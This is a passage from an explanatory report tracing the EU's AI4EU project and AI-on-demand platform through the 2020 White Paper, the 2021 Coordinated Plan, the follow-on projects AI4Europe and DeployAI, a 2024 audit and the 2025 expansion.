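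Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a representative in the group, made a related criticism. It wanted the EU to move from ethics to enforceable rules based on human rights. Both criticisms rest on the worry that companies can sign up to voluntary principles, change nothing, and use them to argue that laws are unnecessary.

Smuha defends the Guidelines by pointing out that the experts meant them to apply on top of existing law and wrote a practical assessment list to avoid an "empty PR-exercise". The group was to advise on regulation in its second report. The Commission later proposed binding rules, so the Guidelines did not prevent legislation, although they may have delayed it.

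The criticism also applies to AI4EU's ethics work, since its guide and design method were voluntary. But several of its researchers agreed with the critics on the main point. Aler Tubella and colleagues wrote that technical tools like theirs needed standards and legislation behind them, and Theodorou wanted legislation to give standards "teeth". Many of the organisations they interviewed preferred soft regulation because they feared that strict rules would make them less competitive. AI4EU's ethics work is best seen as preparation for regulation, because it showed which questions were unclear and what developers might do about them but could not make developers act.

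### The Alliance after October 2025

The European AI Alliance's first big task, in 2018, was to collect comments on the draft ethics guidelines. In October 2025 the Commission published its Apply AI strategy, a plan to get more European companies and public bodies to use AI, and turned the Alliance into the Apply AI Alliance. The new forum brings together AI providers, industry, researchers, public bodies and civil society, mainly to discuss how to introduce AI in sectors such as health care and manufacturing.

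## The White Paper's excellence and trust, and the platform afterwards

AI4EU was just over a year old when the Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. In November 2019, the project's researchers had finished interviewing organisations about the assessment list. The White Paper mentions the platform briefly in the half on investment and uptake, but not in the half on legal rules.

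### The half on excellence

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) uses "ecosystem of excellence" for a set of measures on research, skills, investment and the uptake of AI, and "ecosystem of trust" for the outline of a law, mainly for high-risk uses. The Commission could start on much of the first with its own funding programmes, but the second needed legislation.

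The half on excellence has six numbered actions:

1. revise the Coordinated Plan with the member states by the end of 2020
2. help set up research and testing centres
3. fund networks of universities that offer master's programmes in AI
4. make sure that every member state has at least one hub highly specialised in AI, and start a €100 million investment scheme for AI and blockchain
5. form a new partnership with industry on AI, data and robotics
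6. hold talks with sectors such as health care, leading to an "Adopt AI" programme for public bodies

In section 4.D, on small firms, the Commission wrote that the hubs and the AI-on-demand platform "should be strengthened further". Footnote 22 gives AI4EU's web address. But the fourth action, which comes just after, covers only hubs and finance. In the fifth action, the Commission wanted the new partnership to work with the hubs and the testing facilities, but again did not mention the platform.

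This was still a small advance on the 2018 plan. The Commission expected the Digital Europe programme to pay for the strengthening, and that programme could not start before 2021, AI4EU's last year, so this implied that the platform would outlive the project. The sentence gave no sum or date, and the Commission could still give the work to a different consortium.

The Commission also suggested turning the assessment list, which AI4EU had helped to test, into a "curriculum" for AI developers that training institutions could use. The White Paper puts this suggestion under skills, so even this part of AI4EU's ethics work falls in the half on excellence.

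### The half on trust

The Commission proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk if it was used in a sector where serious risks are likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment system would normally fail the second condition. Some uses would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in public places.

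Suppose a small company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Under the proposal, it might have to train the program on data that represent different groups of people, keep records of those data and of its methods, tell employers how accurate the program is, and allow for human oversight. The program would also have to pass an assessment before going on sale.

The Commission suggested that small firms could get help with that assessment from the Digital Innovation Hubs or from "dedicated online tools". AI4EU's platform would have been an obvious place for such tools, but this half of the White Paper mentions neither the project nor the platform.

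The closest connection is the trial of the assessment list. The Commission started from the Expert Group's seven requirements and reported, as a "key result" of the trial, that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The duties it then proposed include counterparts to all three.

AI4EU's interviews may well have contributed to the finding, but the Commission did not separate them from the other feedback. A lawyer could also have reached the same conclusion by reading the legislation.

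According to *Towards an Interoperable Ecosystem of AI and LT Platforms* (2020), one of AI4EU's main goals was an ethical observatory "to ensure" that European AI projects met high ethical, legal and socio-economic standards. The observatory published articles, which could not ensure that projects met those standards.

The Commission proposed making trustworthiness a selling point through a voluntary quality label for AI that was not high-risk. Companies could choose whether to apply for the label, but those that used it would have to meet its requirements. AI4EU had no comparable way to bind the developers in its catalogue.

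The White Paper placed the platform only under excellence, but some later descriptions link it to both excellence and trust. *AICat* (2025), a paper on cataloguing AI systems to support the AI Act, describes the platform as a hub for solutions and components that contribute to Europe's ecosystem of "excellence and trust".

The half of the White Paper on trust led to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

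### The 2021 Coordinated Plan

The Commission revised the Coordinated Plan on the same day and gave the platform much more space than in 2018. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) names the platform in a chapter title, alongside the hubs and the testing facilities, but its introduction lists that chapter under a shorter title that omits the platform.

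The Commission now wanted a "central European toolbox" that would become the main European marketplace for AI resources. It also explained more clearly how the platform and the hubs would divide the work. The platform would supply algorithms, software, data and computing resources, and a network of up to 210 European Digital Innovation Hubs would distribute them locally. Firms and public bodies could also use the platform directly. In 2018 the duty to cooperate had fallen mostly on the platform, but now the hubs were also supposed to promote the platform.

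AI4EU is named only in a footnote, as the project developing the first version of the platform. The Commission described the platform as "under development" and reported that work to bring in more users, especially from outside the technology sector, had begun in January 2021.

This was probably the work of the projects funded through ICT-49, the follow-up call that had closed the previous June. If so, they took on finding users while AI4EU was still building the software.

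The platform still had no budget or target of its own in the chapter. The hubs were to receive €1.5 billion from the EU and the member states, and the Commission estimated €20 million to €75 million for testing facilities in each sector.

### The projects that took over

Two main projects followed AI4EU. The table uses the figures that the AI-on-Demand Platform (2025) gave in a press release for AI4Europe and DeployAI.

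| Project | Grant | Period | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4EU | €20 million | January 2019–December 2021 | Build the first version |
| AI4Europe | €9 million | June 2022–December 2025 | Maintain and extend it, mainly for researchers |
| DeployAI | €28 million | January 2024–December 2027 | Build and run a version for industry and public bodies |

AI4EU ended five months before AI4Europe began. Fraunhofer's hosting and the ICT-49 projects were meant to keep the platform going in the meantime.

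AI4Europe took over the platform, which was already running. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the partners spent the project's first year maintaining the existing services, refining the standard format for describing catalogue items, designing a decentralised version of the platform, and working on connecting it to computing resources.

The ethics work continued in a different form under AI4Europe, which aimed to build mechanisms for trustworthy AI into the platform that would keep up with EU policy and regulation. The platform still had an ethics guide with assessment tools, and AI4Europe's *AI-on-Demand offering Digital Innovation Hubs and EDIHs support in 5 key areas* presents it to the hubs alongside courses and funding calls.

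One of AI4Europe's expected results was a legal entity to keep the platform running after the project ended. The Commission had earlier expected AI4EU to leave behind a foundation for the same purpose. AI4Europe probably would not have needed to plan another body if a foundation had been able to do this.

Joachim Köhler, who had been AI4EU's technical coordinator, coordinates DeployAI. The project's goal is a "fully operational" platform, mainly for small firms and the public sector, according to FIWARE's *Development and deployment of the European AI-on-demand Platform*. The partners were to base it on requirements from AI4Europe and Pre-PAI, a preparatory project.

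Pre-PAI spent 29% of its staff time finding out what users needed. Its *Stakeholders requirements* (2024) covers hubs, testing facilities, computing and generative AI in 272 pages. AI4EU's call had already asked for a study of user needs, but there were reasons to do another, since DeployAI was aiming more at industry and few firms in 2018 would have thought to ask for generative AI.

### The auditors' findings

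In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, published a report on the EU's AI plans. In their summary, the auditors wrote that EU-funded infrastructure, including testing facilities, data spaces and the AI-on-demand platform, had been "slow to get off the ground".

The European Court of Auditors examined the Digital Europe programme's funding for the platform, which was €29 million, compared with about €110 million for four testing facilities and €437 million for data spaces. At the time of the audit, the Commission had not yet chosen a consortium.

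The auditors gave three reasons. The EU had adopted the programme late, which delayed the first call for bids. The Commission then had to issue the call again. It also needed extra time to assess what users wanted, because it had not done so while preparing the programme.

These criticisms concern the version of the platform that DeployAI was to build, not the one AI4EU delivered in 2021. The criticism about the missing consortium was out of date by the time it was published, since DeployAI had started in January 2024. But DeployAI started almost four years after the Commission wrote that the platform should be strengthened with Digital Europe money.

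Other measures from the White Paper were late too. Most of the new hubs did not start until January 2023, and the last 15 were still not running at the end of that June. The Commission never launched the "Adopt AI" programme and began a study instead. The platform's delay therefore seems to have had as much to do with the new funding programme as with anything AI4EU left behind.

The auditors also found that the hubs, the testing facilities and the platform had no clear instructions on how to work together. Different consortia had set them up at different times, and no one was in charge of coordinating them. The Commission's calls required hubs to coordinate with the platform but did not specify a procedure. AI4EU's own call had much the same weakness, as it had asked for links to the hubs "as appropriate".

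For comparison, the auditors looked at a US plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and small firms data, computing power and testing tools. Users would find all of these through one portal with catalogues and search tools. The EU had no such portal for its AI facilities, although the Commission had promised a "single access point for all users" in April 2018. The auditors thought a portal would make the facilities easier to use.

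AI4EU's effect on companies is hard to measure partly because the Commission had no performance indicators or targets for its AI grants and did not track what they contributed to the "ecosystem of excellence". Under Horizon 2020, it did not collect data on results after projects had ended, so it had no system for finding out whether firms were still using AI4EU's tools in 2022 or 2023.

### The Commission's reply and the 193,510 assets

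The European Commission wrote in its reply to the auditors that its infrastructures for AI innovation, including the platform, were "fully operational as of March 2024". Two pages later, it described them as "in different phases of implementation" and expected their benefits over the coming months and years. These statements are consistent only if "operational" means open for use, even if unfinished.

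The Commission said it had begun developing a new monitoring system in 2023 and planned to run it in close cooperation with the OECD. This work led to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The Commission's main evidence of the platform's progress was that it now offered more than 193,510 AI assets. AI4EU had reported 89 in its catalogue at the end of 2021, so the number appears to have grown more than 2,000-fold in just over two years.

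The two figures probably do not measure the same thing, because the platform does not host everything it lists. According to *From fragmented to connected*, an article in the European Commission's research magazine, the platform collects material from other sites, including Hugging Face, Bonseyes and OpenML. A researcher in Canada who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and data, may therefore add one to the platform's total without ever having heard of the platform.

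AI4EU also made its platform work with OpenML, but the catalogue's 89 items clearly did not include everything on OpenML. That number is closer to a count of what the project and its community had contributed, while the later figure is better understood as the amount of material a user can search.

The article describes the platform after 2025, so it does not prove that the Commission counted this way in March 2024. Still, growth on this scale would be hard to explain if people had added the items one by one. A search across several sites can save researchers time, but the size of the catalogue does not show that many people use it.

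### What the Commission launched in June 2025

On 24 June 2025 the EU expanded its online platform for AI resources, which was already more than five years old. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission launches AI tools on online platform for researchers and industry* (2025) lists new functions including a marketplace, a development tool that requires little programming, and secure ways to use generative AI. The official press release also describes an expansion, whereas Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils online platform dedicated to artificial intelligence tools* says that the EU "launched a global platform" that day.

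The expanded platform has two tracks. The research track offers a catalogue, search tools and an online laboratory for experiments. According to the press release, it contains over 500,000 "harvested" assets, and the word "harvested" supports the explanation of the earlier figure. The version that the AI-on-Demand Platform (2025) posted on its own site the next day omits the word, so a reader could easily take all 500,000 for the platform's own material.

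The industry track is for companies and public bodies that want to build an AI application, train it on European supercomputers and run it on servers in Europe. It also has an online shop for AI products and a directory of European start-ups.

Some of this continues the work of AI4EU, which already had a catalogue, a single login and a visual editor for assembling applications. The current AI Builder does much the same job as that editor. The clearest advance is direct access to the EU's supercomputers for training models, which the platform advertised in 2025. The Commission had promised access to computing power in 2018, and AI4EU had included it among its goals.

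The Commission's picture of a typical user has also changed. The 2018 strategy describes experts from a hub visiting a maker of metal parts and doing most of the technical work. In the magazine article, the staff of a small agricultural technology company search for satellite and soil data, build a model in the AI Builder and test it on a supercomputer themselves. A company that can do this already has people who understand AI, so the example shows little about how the platform would help the firms without expertise that worried the Commission in 2018.

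The press release gives the number of assets, partners and euros, but not users, whereas AI4EU had reported more than 400 registered users of its main tool.

### The platform since then

The platform was also part of the Commission's broader plans for 2025. *New AI tools on online platform for researchers and industry* (2025), a notice from the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, links the June tools to the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission's programme for strengthening European AI. The notice describes central access to a "common AI toolbox" as a way to increase the EU's capabilities, wording close to the Commission's in 2021.

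The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025, two months before AI4Europe was due to end. It focused on uptake, which was also the task of DeployAI, the project continuing work on the platform in 2026. According to the magazine article, DeployAI is trying to bring the platform "to market" and link it more closely to industry and public services.

The same article says that AI4EU laid the platform's foundations. It also says that "until recently" Europe's researchers had no widely used common gateway for sharing tools, data and computing power. That period includes all three years of AI4EU.

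DeployAI's grant runs until December 2027. By then the EU will have supported the platform for nine years, with €57 million from the three main grants alone. The platform will then need either a fourth grant or a legal entity that can cover its own costs.
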